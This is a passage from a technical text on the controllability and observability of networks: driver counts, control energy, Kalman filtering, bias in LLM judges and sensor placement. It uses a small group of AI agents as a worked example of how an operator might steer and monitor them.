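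A network needs fewer drivers when it has more links and when those links are spread more evenly across its nodes. In a random network with an average of $\langle k \rangle$ links per node, counting both directions, the driver fraction falls roughly as $e^{-\langle k \rangle/2}$ when $\langle k \rangle$ is large. With ten links per node, that is about 0.7%. Networks with a few heavily connected hubs and many sparsely connected nodes are much harder to control. The extreme case is a star, in which one hub sends to $N - 1$ other nodes. It needs $N - 1$ drivers because the hub can pass on only one independent signal. Zhao and Zhou showed that the 2011 formula for the expected number of drivers is exact only when incoming and outgoing links have the same distribution, and that otherwise it can underestimate the number.

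Liu and colleagues also reported that drivers tend not to be hubs. They divided the nodes of model networks into three equal groups by number of links, and found a much higher share of drivers in the least connected group than in the most connected. In the real networks, the drivers had fewer links than the average node, or about as many.

A network usually has many maximum matchings, each with its own drivers, and sampling only a few of them can mislead. In *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2013) matched the least connected nodes first, which made well-connected nodes more likely to be left over as drivers. In a network of world trade, where 66% of the nodes had 20 links or fewer, this method found a smallest driver set that contained none of those nodes and 89% of the others. Even when Zhang and colleagues sampled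 10,000 driver sets at random, the drivers in a few networks had at least as many links as the average node.

Most of the difference came from the direction of the links. If links run mainly from hubs to minor nodes, few links point at the hubs, so the hubs are often unmatched and have to be drivers. Reversing links in real networks so that they ran this way usually raised the average number of links at the drivers, although it lowered the average in one yeast gene network. A coordinator that instructs many agents and takes instructions from none of them is such a hub and will always be a driver.

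### When the state is on the links

In all these results, a node has one value and sends it along all its outgoing links. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) puts the state variables on the links instead. Each node then acts like a switchboard, turning its incoming signals into outgoing ones, and can send a different signal along each link. According to Liu and Barabási, the drivers are then the nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, plus one node from each connected part of the network in which every node has as many outgoing as incoming links.

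This reverses several earlier findings. Drivers are now often hubs, and gene regulatory networks become particularly easy to control. Among the four agents, only the planner has more outgoing than incoming links, so it is the only driver. The operator has to set the planner's two messages separately, which requires two inputs at one node, but can then control the network even if the workers are identical. For AI agents, the choice of model depends on whether an agent sends the same text to all its readers or writes to each one separately.

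### The dispute over node dynamics

Network data seldom include links from a node to itself, so Liu and colleagues' calculation usually had zeros on the diagonal of $A$. In their continuous-time model, a zero there means that a node keeps its value until something else acts on it. In a discrete-time model like that of the four agents, it means that a node's next value does not depend directly on its current one.

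In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that real nodes change without outside influence. Molecules degrade, neurons return to a resting level, and species have their own rates of birth and death. They added that many natural systems return to rest after any disturbance, but a continuous-time network cannot do so if the diagonal of $A$ is all zeros, because its eigenvalues then add up to zero. If each node has a free decay rate, every node can be matched to itself. One input signal is then enough for any network, including the yeast gene network that seemed to need separate inputs at 96.5% of its nodes. The signal may have to enter at several places, since every node must lie downstream of at least one of them.

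Their simplest proof connects one signal to every node, deletes all the links between nodes, and gives every node a different decay rate. Because the nodes respond to the shared signal at different speeds, a well-timed signal can bring each of them to its own target. One controllable choice of parameters is enough for structural controllability, so the network remains structurally controllable when the links are restored, and only special parameter values make it uncontrollable. Since the proof needs no links between nodes, we can learn little from the result about how wiring affects control.

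Cowan and colleagues called the idea of running a real network from one input "neither reasonable nor practical". They took this as evidence that structural controllability was the wrong question, and thought engineers should ask instead whether a system is almost uncontrollable. They added that one input might bring many variables to their targets for a moment, but could hold only one combination of them at a chosen value.

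Defenders of the driver counts have a good reply, which Liu and Barabási set out in their 2016 review. Giving every node the same self-term $w$ changes $A$ to $A + wI$, and this leaves the rank of the controllability matrix as it was:

$$\mathrm{rank}\,[B,\; AB,\; \dots,\; A^{N-1}B] = \mathrm{rank}\,[B,\; (A+wI)B,\; \dots,\; (A+wI)^{N-1}B]$$

A driver count made with zeros on the diagonal is therefore correct for any network whose nodes all decay at the same rate, and such a network can be stable. The count falls to one only if the rates can vary freely. If a network has two kinds of node with different decay rates, the number of drivers is lowest when the two kinds are equally common and rises as either becomes more common. Cowan and colleagues conceded that ignoring decay may be reasonable when the operator acts much faster than the nodes decay.

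The four agents all keep 0.5 of their deviation, so they need two inputs, as they would with no memory. If worker 3's memory were 0.49, one input would be enough in theory, but it might have to be as large as the −80,000 calculated earlier. So when nodes are nearly alike, the matching count is probably a better guide to how many inputs an operator needs than the theorem that one input is enough.

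### What the wiring shows about observability

By duality, reversing every link turns these results into results about sensors. In a structurally observable system, every node has a path to some sensor, and every set of nodes sends to at least as many receivers (counting sensors) as it has members. Without memory, the two workers fail the second condition because the reviewer is their only receiver. Adding a second sensor at either worker fixes this. Reversing the links doesn't change the size of the maximum matching, so the smallest number of independent readings equals the smallest number of independent inputs.

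In 2013 Liu, Slotine and Barabási proposed a simpler rule, meant for nonlinear systems as well. It uses an inference diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that influence it, because measuring the first gives information about the others. The diagram's strongly connected components are the largest groups in which every variable has a path to every other. A root component has no arrows from outside, so its variables influence nothing beyond the group. The rule is to measure at least one variable in each root component. For the four agents, the reviewer is the only root component, so the rule requires only one sensor, on the reviewer.

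These measurements are necessary because nothing outside a root component is affected by what happens inside it. *Observability of Complex Systems* confirms this on a model of signalling in cells with 100 state variables. In each of 100 trials, sensors on a random half of the variables left part of the starting state undetermined. The undetermined values all belonged to unmeasured variables that influenced no others. Because half of the variables were measured, though, the trials are a weak test of whether one sensor per root component is enough.

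Following this rule does not in general guarantee observability. Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2018), in *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability*, consider three nodes in a row, where the middle node exchanges influence with both ends and no node has a self-term. All three belong to one component, so the rule allows the sensor to go on any of them. A sensor on the middle node fails, even though that node receives input from both others, because it receives only a weighted sum of the two end nodes and no later reading separates them. A sensor at either end works as long as every link is present.

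The rule uses the accessibility condition from Lin's theorem but omits the condition on dilations. This is safe in a linear network if every node has its own free self-term. Cowan and Liu differed on this same assumption.

Nonlinear links cause a different problem. Aguirre and colleagues illustrate it with the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos:

$$\dot{x} = -y - z, \qquad \dot{y} = x + ay, \qquad \dot{z} = b + z(x - c)$$

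Again all three variables form one component, so the rule does not distinguish between them. An observer can work out the state anywhere from $y$ and its first two derivatives. With $z$ and its first two derivatives, this fails at $z = 0$, because $x$ affects $z$ only through the product $zx$, which is zero there. Adding the third derivative of $z$ fixes this, so $z$ can still serve as a sensor, but it is a much poorer one than $y$. Aguirre and colleagues' index of observability is 0.133 for $y$, 0.022 for $x$ and 0.006 for $z$.

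They describe a corrected rule that deletes the nonlinear links before looking for root components, since those links may vanish. In the Rössler system this leaves only $x$ and $y$ in the root component, so the sensor should go on one of them. Even the corrected rule gives only necessary conditions. *A symbolic network-based nonlinear theory for dynamical systems observability* (Letellier, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, 2018) gives a finer method. It marks each interaction as linear, polynomial or rational (a ratio of polynomials), and computes a score for each choice of sensors without needing the interactions' exact strengths.

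A diagram of which nodes are linked can also be too coarse when a node has several internal variables. Aguirre and colleagues give each node three, $x$, $y$ and $z$, where $z$ responds to $x$ but has no effect on $x$ or $y$. If the nodes pass on only $x$, nobody can determine $z$ without measuring it at every node, even if the diagram passes every test for observability. The network's observability depends on which variable the nodes exchange as well as on which nodes are linked. An AI agent surely has more than one internal variable, so a map of which agents communicate can't establish on its own whether their network is observable.

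### Symmetry

If the parameters vary independently, the exceptions to "almost all values" are too rare to matter. But people who build networks often set parameters equal on purpose, which can make a system one of the exceptions.

Suppose that we can swap some nodes without changing the network, the inputs or the outputs. If $P$ is the matrix that performs the swap, this means that $PA = AP$, $PB = B$ and $CP = C$. Applying $P$ to the state equation gives

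$$P\,x(t+1) = PA\,x(t) + PB\,u(t) = A\,[P\,x(t)] + B\,u(t)$$

The swapped state obeys the same equation with the same inputs. If the swapped nodes start equal, they stay equal whatever the operator does, so the system is not controllable. It is not observable either, because $CP = C$ means that two starting states that differ only by the swap give identical readings forever.

The loss grows with the number of copies. With ten identical workers instead of two, the group has twelve state variables, but an operator acting through the planner can still move it from zero in only three independent directions. Full control would require a separate input at nine of the ten workers.

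If the two workers forget at the same rate ($m_3 = m_2$), the determinant above is zero for any link strengths, so the operator can't control them independently even when the links differ. For example, if the planner influenced worker 2 twice as strongly as worker 3, the operator could only move the two workers in a fixed ratio of two to one. With these equal rates, different instructions won't help if they are all scaled versions of the same signal.

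Equal link strengths can have a large effect on the number of drivers. Take networks in which every link runs both ways and no node has a self-term. The matching formula gives the count when the strength in each direction is free, and Liu and Barabási give the count when all strengths are equal:

| Network of $N$ nodes | Drivers, free strengths | Drivers, equal strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 |
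| Ring | 1 | 2 |
| Star | $N - 2$ | $N - 2$ |
| Every node linked to every other | 1 | $N - 1$ |

The wiring in the last row needs either one driver or nearly as many drivers as nodes, depending on the link strengths. The earlier finding that dense networks are easy to control does not hold when all links have equal strength. As links are added to a random two-way network with equal strengths, the fraction of nodes that must be drivers falls at first, then rises to $(N-1)/N$ when every pair is linked.

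Strong structural controllability guarantees that a network is controllable for every nonzero value of its free parameters, including equal ones. The four agents have this property if the operator can instruct worker 2 as well as the planner. In the eigenvalue test, an uncontrollable combination must give zero weight to every node with an input, here the planner and worker 2. Because the planner sends to worker 3, worker 3 must then have zero weight too, and zero weight on worker 2 forces zero weight on the reviewer in the same way. All four weights are therefore zero, so no uncontrollable combination exists, whatever the strengths and memories are. Sensors at worker 2 and the reviewer give the matching guarantee for observability.

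### Links that fail or change

Liu and colleagues also sorted links by what happens when they fail. A link is critical if losing it raises the number of drivers, redundant if it appears in no maximum matching, and ordinary otherwise. Most of their real networks had few or no critical links. In the four-agent network without memory, every link is ordinary, so two drivers are still enough after any single link fails, though they may have to be a different two. For example, if the planner loses its link to worker 2, no agent sends to worker 2, so the second input has to go there.

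In many networks the links switch on and off, and the order matters. If the workers report to the reviewer in the morning and the planner instructs the workers in the afternoon, nothing the planner does that day reaches the reviewer before the next morning. A diagram that combines the whole day's links would show a path from planner to reviewer, even though no message could have followed it that day.

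Links that change over time can also make a network easier to control. *The Fundamental Advantages of Temporal Networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2017) compared such networks with static counterparts. The changing networks became controllable sooner and took orders of magnitude less control energy (the sum of the squared inputs) to steer.

Changing when the planner instructs the workers has a similar effect in the four-agent example. If the workers stay identical but the planner instructs worker 2 only at even steps and worker 3 only at odd steps, the symmetry breaks and the operator can control all four agents through the planner. To reach the same target as before, with worker 2 at 1, worker 3 at −1 and the others at zero, the operator applies the inputs −4, 6, −3 and 0.5. This takes about 2,200 times less control energy than when the links were always on and worker 3's memory was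 0.3.

These inputs work only if the operator knows the timetable. If the timetable is off by one step, the same four inputs put worker 2 at −1 and worker 3 at 1.

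## Effort, noise and numerical precision

Two networks can both pass the rank test for controllability but need very different amounts of control energy. Engineers measure the difference with Gramians.

### The two Gramians

The controllability Gramian over $T$ steps is

$$W_c = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} A^{\tau} B B^\top (A^\top)^{\tau}$$

When $T = n$, this equals $M_c M_c^\top$. If a controllable system starts at zero, the least energy that brings it to a state $x_f$ in $T$ steps is

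$$E_{\min} = x_f^\top\, W_c^{-1}\, x_f$$

and the inputs that achieve it are $u(t) = B^\top (A^\top)^{T-t-1} W_c^{-1} x_f$. For a machine, this sum of squared inputs may correspond to fuel or electricity, but an instruction to an AI agent has no obvious unit of size, so for agents the figures below matter mainly as ratios.

Moving the state one unit along an eigenvector of $W_c$ takes energy $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the cost of the hardest direction, and if it is zero, no amount of energy is enough. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, compare it with other ways of reducing the Gramian to one number. For the four agents over four steps, with an input at the planner, three of these measures are:

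| Measure of $W_c$ | Meaning | Identical workers | Worker 3 keeps 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1 divided by the energy for the hardest direction | 0 | 0.0000145 |
| Determinant | Its square root is proportional to the volume of states within reach of energy 1 | 0 | 0.00000625 |
| Trace | Sum of all squared deviations after one push of size 1 | 3.42 | 3.18 |

When the workers differ, the hardest direction takes energy of about 69,000. The trace of $W_c$ does not reveal this, and it is higher for the group that the operator cannot control. Lindmark and Altafini (2018) warn in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems* that a large trace does not guarantee controllability. The trace is also a poor guide to the average energy. Over random targets of length 1, that average is the trace of $W_c^{-1}$ divided by $n$, which is about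 17,000 here, whereas estimating it as $n$ divided by the trace of $W_c$ gives 1.3.

The energy needed depends as much on the state the operator asks for as on the network. Lindmark and Altafini prove that bringing one node $i$ from 0 to 1, wherever the others end up, takes energy $1/W_{ii}$, where $W_{ii}$ is its diagonal entry in $W_c$. For worker 2 this is 1.6, but bringing worker 2 to 1, worker 3 to −1 and the other two to 0 takes 135,145.

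The observability Gramian has the same form:

$$W_o = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} (A^\top)^{\tau} C^\top C A^{\tau}$$

If the system starts in state $x$ and receives no input, $x^\top W_o\, x$ is the sum of its squared readings. An eigenvector of $W_o$ with a small eigenvalue is a pattern in the starting state that barely affects the readings, so slight noise can hide it. If each reading has an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$ and no disturbances act on the state, the least-squares estimate of the starting state has error covariance $\sigma^2 W_o^{-1}$.

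### A chain of ten nodes

Pasqualetti and colleagues use a simple chain to show how fast the effort can grow. Each node passes half its value to the next, and the nodes have no memory. With ten nodes and an input at node 1, the controllability matrix is diagonal, with entries $1, 1/2, 1/4, \dots, 1/512$. It has full rank, so the chain is controllable. But an input at node 1 reaches node 10 at 1/512 of its original size, so moving node 10 by one unit requires an input of 512 and an energy of $512^2 = 2^{18}$, or 262,144. Extra time doesn't help, because every input has left the chain after ten steps.

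A sensor on the last node can also be used to work out where the first node started. A unit deviation at node 1 shows up as 1/512 in a single reading, nine steps later. The observer has to multiply that reading by 512, which also multiplies its error, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of about 5 in the estimate. If the observer could restart the chain from the same state and average many runs with independent errors, it would need 262,144 runs to bring the error down to 0.01, which a sensor on node 1 would achieve with one reading.

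A second driver at node 6 puts every node within four links of a driver, and the worst-case energy falls to about 256. A second sensor at node 5 cuts the error for node 1 from about 5 to 0.16.

The weakening at each link causes all of this. If every link passed on the full value, moving the last node by one unit would take an energy of 1. A pipeline of agents that each corrected half of the deviation they received would behave like the weakening chain. Early mistakes and early corrections would both have little effect on the final output, and someone who read only that output would learn little about the first agent.

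### How energy grows with the size of the network

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a general bound for stable networks whose links are equally strong in both directions. If $k$ of the $n$ nodes are drivers and $\rho$ is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of $A$, then over any number of steps

$$\lambda_{\min}(W_c) \;\le\; \frac{\rho^{\,2(\lceil n/k \rceil - 1)}}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\lceil n/k \rceil$ is $n/k$ rounded up. Take 100 nodes and $\rho = 0.9$. With one driver, the hardest direction needs energy of at least 220 million. With ten drivers, the bound is only 1.3, although the true figure may be much higher. If the number of drivers stays fixed as such a network grows, the worst-case energy rises at least exponentially. Keeping it below a fixed limit requires a number of drivers that grows in proportion to the network, whereas the rank test may be satisfied with one driver at any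 size.

Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, found the same pattern in continuous time. With $N_D$ drivers among $N$ nodes, the largest energy grows roughly as $e^{N/N_D}$, which they checked against several real networks. The energies for different directions in real networks spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude with a single driver, but driving every node made even the hardest direction reachable with a feasible amount of energy. By duality, reducing the number of sensors increases the variance of an estimate in the same way. In networks where links are two-way and the same nodes serve as drivers and sensors, the direction that takes the most energy to reach also has the most uncertain estimate.

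The energy needed to move a system in an average direction may matter little to an operator with modest aims. Yan and colleagues found that the easiest $N_D$ directions require little energy even when there are few drivers, and they note that many systems, such as those that control body movement, only need to work within a small set of directions. They also suggest that the directions requiring the most energy may protect a system by keeping it out of undesirable states. Brain networks may be an example. According to *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019), models of them are controllable from any single region in theory, but the smallest eigenvalue can be so close to zero that it is hard to compute.

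### When the calculation itself fails

The minimum-energy formula requires inverting the Gramian. In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tested whether a computer can do this accurately enough to be useful. They generated random networks of about 100 nodes with an average of ten links per node. Every node had a self-term, so one input was enough in theory to control the network. They picked drivers at random, calculated the best inputs for a given target, and counted an attempt as a success if the calculated end state came within $10^{-6}$ of the target.

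The calculation's success rate rose abruptly from zero to nearly one as the fraction of nodes used as drivers passed about 0.20. As networks grew, the change became sharper and the threshold rose slowly. Choosing the most or the least connected nodes as drivers made almost no difference.

The figure of 0.20 depends on the networks, the time allowed and the required accuracy, so it is not a general constant. But it is relevant to the dispute over self-terms between Cowan's group and the defenders of driver counts, because Sun and Motter report that the number of drivers needed in practice is far less sensitive to such details.

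The system also took enormous detours. With drivers at 15% of the nodes, the average path had a length of about 100,000, although the target was only 0.01 away from the starting state. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, explains the cause with two nodes:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1$$

Suppose that $x_1$ is positive and the operator wants $x_2$ to be slightly lower. The input doesn't reach $x_2$ directly, and $x_2$ falls only while $x_1$ is negative. Even if the target is close, the operator has to push $x_1$ below zero, wait for $x_2$ to drop, and then bring $x_1$ back. In a large network with few drivers, the operator must steer many nodes this way at once. Sun and Motter give this as a reason why linear control can fail on nonlinear systems, since a linear approximation holds only near the starting state and the path leaves that region.

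Greater numerical precision does little to reduce the number of drivers needed. The ratio of the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue to its largest measures how accurately a computer can invert it. Sun and Motter estimate that control succeeds when this ratio is above roughly the rounding error divided by the tolerated distance from the target. For ordinary 16-digit arithmetic and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, that threshold is $10^{-16}/10^{-6} = 10^{-10}$. Each extra digit lowers the threshold tenfold, but the ratio falls exponentially as drivers are removed. An extra digit therefore saves only a few drivers, which hardly changes the fraction required in a large network.

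A rank calculation can fail to reveal that a system takes a very large amount of energy to control. Sun and Motter give the example of a continuous-time chain in which each node's rate of change equals the value of the node before it. Its controllability matrix is the identity, which has full rank and is perfectly conditioned. Yet with ten nodes, moving the last by one unit within one unit of time takes energy of at least 2.5 trillion, because the input has to act through ten successive integrations.

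Extra digits also don't correct errors in the model or in carrying out the inputs. In the example of four agents with worker 3's memory at 0.3, the inputs −200, 280, −128 and 19 were supposed to leave worker 3 at −1 and the reviewer at zero. If worker 3's memory is really 0.31, the same inputs leave worker 3 at −0.71 and the reviewer at −0.5. If the model is right but the first input is off by 1%, the reviewer misses its target by 1.4. Nobody knows the coefficients of a group of AI agents to anywhere near 1% accuracy, if such coefficients exist at all, so these errors would probably limit control of the agents long before numerical precision did.

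### Localized networks

Pasqualetti and colleagues found a way to keep the control energy from growing with the size of the network. They divide the network into clusters and use drivers to cancel the inputs each cluster receives from its neighbours, which requires a driver at every node that links to another cluster. The energy then depends on the clusters and on how strongly they are linked. If the link strengths and numbers of links are bounded, the energy need not rise with the total number of nodes.

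Duan, Nishikawa and Motter (2022), in *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*, show that many networks suit this local approach even if they don't divide into clusters. They give each link a length that is short when the link is strong relative to the strongest in the network, and define the information distance between two nodes as the length of the shortest path between them. A network is localized if each node interacts strongly only with a small neighbourhood of nodes, as measured by this distance. In 50 real networks and several standard models, they drew a boundary around each node beyond which every interaction was weaker than 5% of that node's strongest. The average neighbourhood contained less than 5% of the nodes in every network, and less than 1% in nearly nine out of ten.

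In a localized network, the worst-case energy grows almost exponentially, or faster, with the information distance from the drivers to the farthest node. Every node therefore needs a driver nearby, which can require many drivers. In their tests, Duan and colleagues used 2,500 drivers for 3,907 generators in the eastern US power grid, 600 for 638 regions of the brain, and 2,200 for 2,290 cities in a model of an epidemic.

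Working out what the drivers should do is much easier. The best response to a disturbance mostly involves nodes near where the disturbance began, so drivers that use measurements only from nearby nodes can perform nearly as well as the best central controller. Locality therefore reduces computation and communication, but not the number of drivers needed. If groups of AI agents turn out to be localized, a supervisor could design corrections for a large group piece by piece, but would still need direct access to agents in every part of it.

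### The error of a Kalman filter

The observability Gramian concerns the starting state, while an operator usually wants to know the state now. The Kalman filter tracks its own uncertainty about the present state in an error covariance matrix $P$, whose diagonal gives the variance of the error in each state variable. At each step the matrix changes twice:

$$P^- = A P A^\top + Q, \qquad P^{-1} = (P^-)^{-1} + C^\top R^{-1} C$$

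Here $Q$ and $R$ are the covariances of the process noise and the measurement noise, and $P^-$ is the uncertainty just before a reading. The first equation carries the old uncertainty forward and adds the new disturbance. The second adds the information in the reading.

If an agent keeps all of its deviation from step to step, with process noise of variance 1 and measurement noise of variance 2, the filter's error variance settles into a cycle of 2 before each reading and 1 after it. The next disturbance raises it to 2 again, so watching for longer does not bring it below 1. *Information-Based Sensor Placement for Data-Driven Estimation of Unsteady Flows* (2023) notes that the long-run error variance of a stable filter does not depend on the operator's initial uncertainty.

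If the sensors cannot detect a pattern at all, their readings do not reduce the filter's uncertainty about it. With identical workers and a sensor only at the reviewer, the error in the estimated gap between the workers settles at the full size of the gap's fluctuations, and even a perfect sensor at the reviewer would not lower it. Observability can take any degree between this case and a direct reading. Suppose that the first node of the ten-node chain starts with a deviation of unknown sign and typical size 1. Although the chain is observable, a reading at the far end with an error of 0.01 reduces the uncertainty only from 1 to 0.98.

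Adding sensors reduces error only gradually. *Sensor Placement for Optimal Kalman Filtering* (2015) proves that the number of sensors needed for a fixed level of error grows in proportion to the size of the system. With a fixed number of sensors, the time needed to observe the system grows only with the logarithm of its size.

### Fisher information

Fisher information gives a limit that applies to every unbiased method of estimation, including the Kalman filter. It measures how sharply the probability of the readings changes when the state changes slightly. For a linear system with normally distributed measurement noise and no process noise, the Fisher information about the starting state is

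$$F = M_o^\top\, \mathcal{R}^{-1} M_o$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the covariance of the errors in all the readings together. The Cramér-Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate can have an error covariance below $F^{-1}$. If the errors are independent and have variance 1, $F$ is simply the observability Gramian.

Process noise makes later readings less useful for estimating an earlier state. Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel (2024), in *Duality of Stochastic Observability and Constructability and Links to Fisher Information*, show that readings taken long before or after the moment of interest become irrelevant, because disturbances in between weaken their connection to the state at that moment. Suppose each node in the ten-node chain receives random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 at every step. Even with a perfect sensor on the last node, the error in estimating node 1's starting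 value is about 5.9, because the disturbances reach the last node along with the signal.

Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel distinguish observability, which concerns the starting state, from constructability, which concerns the final one. The difference is large in a chain without memory. After ten steps, nothing remains of the starting values, so an operator who knows the inputs knows the present state, up to recent disturbances, without any readings. An auditor who wants to know which agent introduced an error has a harder problem, because they must recover an earlier state.

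Engineers can estimate Fisher information for nonlinear systems by simulation. In *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation*, Cellini, Boyacıoğlu and colleagues (2025) slightly raise and lower each variable's starting value, rerun the simulation with the same inputs, and record how the sensor readings change. From these changes they compute an observability matrix and then a lower limit on the estimation error for each variable. This limit is infinite for variables the sensors cannot reveal. The inputs to a nonlinear system can determine how much the sensors reveal. In simulations of a small drone whose sensors measured only angles, for example, wind direction was observable while the drone changed its heading but not while it flew straight.

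Cellini and colleagues also point out that, in such systems, a Kalman filter uses a reading correctly only if its current estimate is already fairly accurate, and that it can become unstable in directions that the sensors barely measure. Its accuracy may then fall far short of the best that Fisher information allows.

### Bias does not average out

So far the measurement errors have been random, with an average of zero. Bias is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If $N$ readings have independent random errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, but averaging does not reduce a bias shared by all the readings. A bias of 0.01 in the readings at the end of the ten-node chain would shift the estimate of node 1 by 5.12, however often the observer repeated the experiment.

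This matters when one language model scores the output of another, a common way of measuring an agent's behaviour. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate the sources of error in such scores. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, the model gives $m$ answers to each, and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$ score every answer. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

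The terms come from differences between questions, random variation between answers, leftover noise, and the fixed leniency or strictness of each judge. Asking more questions shrinks every term except the last.

Zhu and colleagues measured these terms on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions scored from 1 to 10, using five models that both answered the questions and judged the answers. For the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, with one answer per question and one judge, the random terms add up to 0.04 and the judge term is 0.95. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut the random part to 0.0004 but leave the judge term unchanged. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99. Rotating through all five judges cancels their average differences and takes no more scores than using one judge. With five scores per question, a single judge ranked a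 different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials, compared with 20% under rotation.

Averaging repeated readings from one judge reduces noise much less than averaging independent readings, because the judge's errors are correlated. If $K$ readings each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/K]$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times on each item and took a majority vote. For judges from the Qwen3 family on a deliberately tricky benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, even infinitely many readings would reduce the standard deviation of their average by only 2.5% compared with a single reading. The smallest judge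 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Combining judges from different model families did not make their errors independent.

Rotation removes only the differences between judges. A bias shared by the whole panel stays in the average, and Zhu and colleagues note that their method cannot remove it. In control terms, an unknown bias is one more state variable, with an eigenvalue of 1 because it never changes. If the agents' deviations fade on their own, as in the four-agent group, whatever remains in the average reading after a long time without inputs is bias. But if an agent keeps all of its deviation, a constant reading of 1 could mean a deviation of 1 and an accurate sensor, or no deviation and a sensor that reads 1 too high. Each additional sensor with its own unknown bias adds one reading and one unknown, so the operator can separate deviation from bias only with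 a reference of known accuracy.

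## Choosing where to place sensors and drivers

An operator who can afford $k$ sensors has to decide where to put them. Let $V$ be the set of possible locations, and let $f(S)$ score how well sensors at the locations in $S$ reveal the state. The score might be the rank of the observability matrix or one of the Gramian measures. The placement problem is then

$$\max_{S \subseteq V,\; |S| = k} f(S)$$

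With the controllability matrix or Gramian in the score, the same problem covers drivers.

For the four agents with identical workers, there are only six ways to place two sensors:

| Sensors on | Rank of the observability matrix |
|---|---|
| The reviewer and either worker | 4 |
| The planner and the reviewer | 3 |
| Both workers | 3 |
| The planner and either worker | 2 |

Only the pairs in the first row determine the whole state. For example, if there are no inputs and the readings are 0.2 and then 0.5 from worker 2, and 0 and then −0.1 from the reviewer, the planner must have started at 0.8 and worker 3 at −0.4.

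An operator with sensors on the planner and the reviewer can't recover every agent's starting value, however long the operator watches. The planner receives nothing from the workers, so its readings contain no information about them. The reviewer receives only the sum of the workers' values, so its readings can't separate one worker from the other. Sensors on both workers also fail, because the reviewer's starting value doesn't affect any other agent and so never shows up in the workers' readings.

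Larger networks have too many sets to check. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) considers where to install ten high-voltage links in a model of the European power grid. With 2,701 possible locations, there are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ choices.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A maximum matching quickly gives the fewest independent input signals needed to control a network, even a very large one. *Minimal Controllability Problems* (Olshevsky, 2013) addresses a similar but much harder problem, which is to find the fewest state variables that inputs must affect directly to make the system controllable, given the exact matrix $A$.

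Matching counts signals, each of which may enter at many nodes, while Olshevsky's problem counts the nodes that must receive a signal directly. If ten agents have different memories and no links between them, one signal broadcast to all ten can control them, as Cowan and colleagues proved, so the matching count is one. Olshevsky's count is ten because the operator still has to reach every agent directly.

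Matching leaves the link strengths free, while Olshevsky takes them as given, so his answer depends on the eigenvectors of $A$.

If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvalue test requires every left eigenvector to give nonzero weight to at least one variable with an input. To use the fewest inputs, the operator must therefore find the smallest set of variables that includes at least one with nonzero weight in each left eigenvector. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

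Olshevsky proved that any hitting set problem can be written as a controllability problem. In one example, he starts with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. No single number belongs to all four sets, but any two of the three numbers hit every set. He builds a matrix with eight state variables whose eigenvectors encode these sets. Controlling it takes inputs at three variables, two for the sets and one that the construction always requires. A fast method for finding the fewest inputs would therefore also solve hitting set problems quickly. For some constant $c$, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a number of inputs within a factor of $c \log n$ of the minimum.

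The search is also hard when control must be guaranteed at every nonzero link strength. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a colouring test for this guarantee. The drivers start black and all other nodes start white. Whenever a black node sends to exactly one white node, that node turns black too. The guarantee holds if and only if every node ends up black. With drivers at the planner and worker 2, the planner turns worker 3 black and worker 2 turns the reviewer black. With a driver at the planner alone, the process stops immediately because the planner sends to two white nodes. The test is quick to run, but finding the smallest set of drivers that passes it is NP-hard.

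Surprisingly, the problem gets harder if the operator wants to reach only one particular state. Ballotta and colleagues report that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than putting a driver on every node. Full control requires covering eigenvectors, and each driver covers some of them by itself. To reach one target, the drivers must together produce one particular vector, and adding a driver may bring the operator no closer until another is in place.

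### The greedy algorithm

For large networks, engineers usually add one location at a time. The greedy algorithm starts with no locations, tries each one, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. When placing sensors on the four agents with rank as the score, it picks the reviewer first, because the reviewer alone gives a rank of 3, compared with 2 for a worker and 1 for the planner. Adding either worker then raises the rank to 4.

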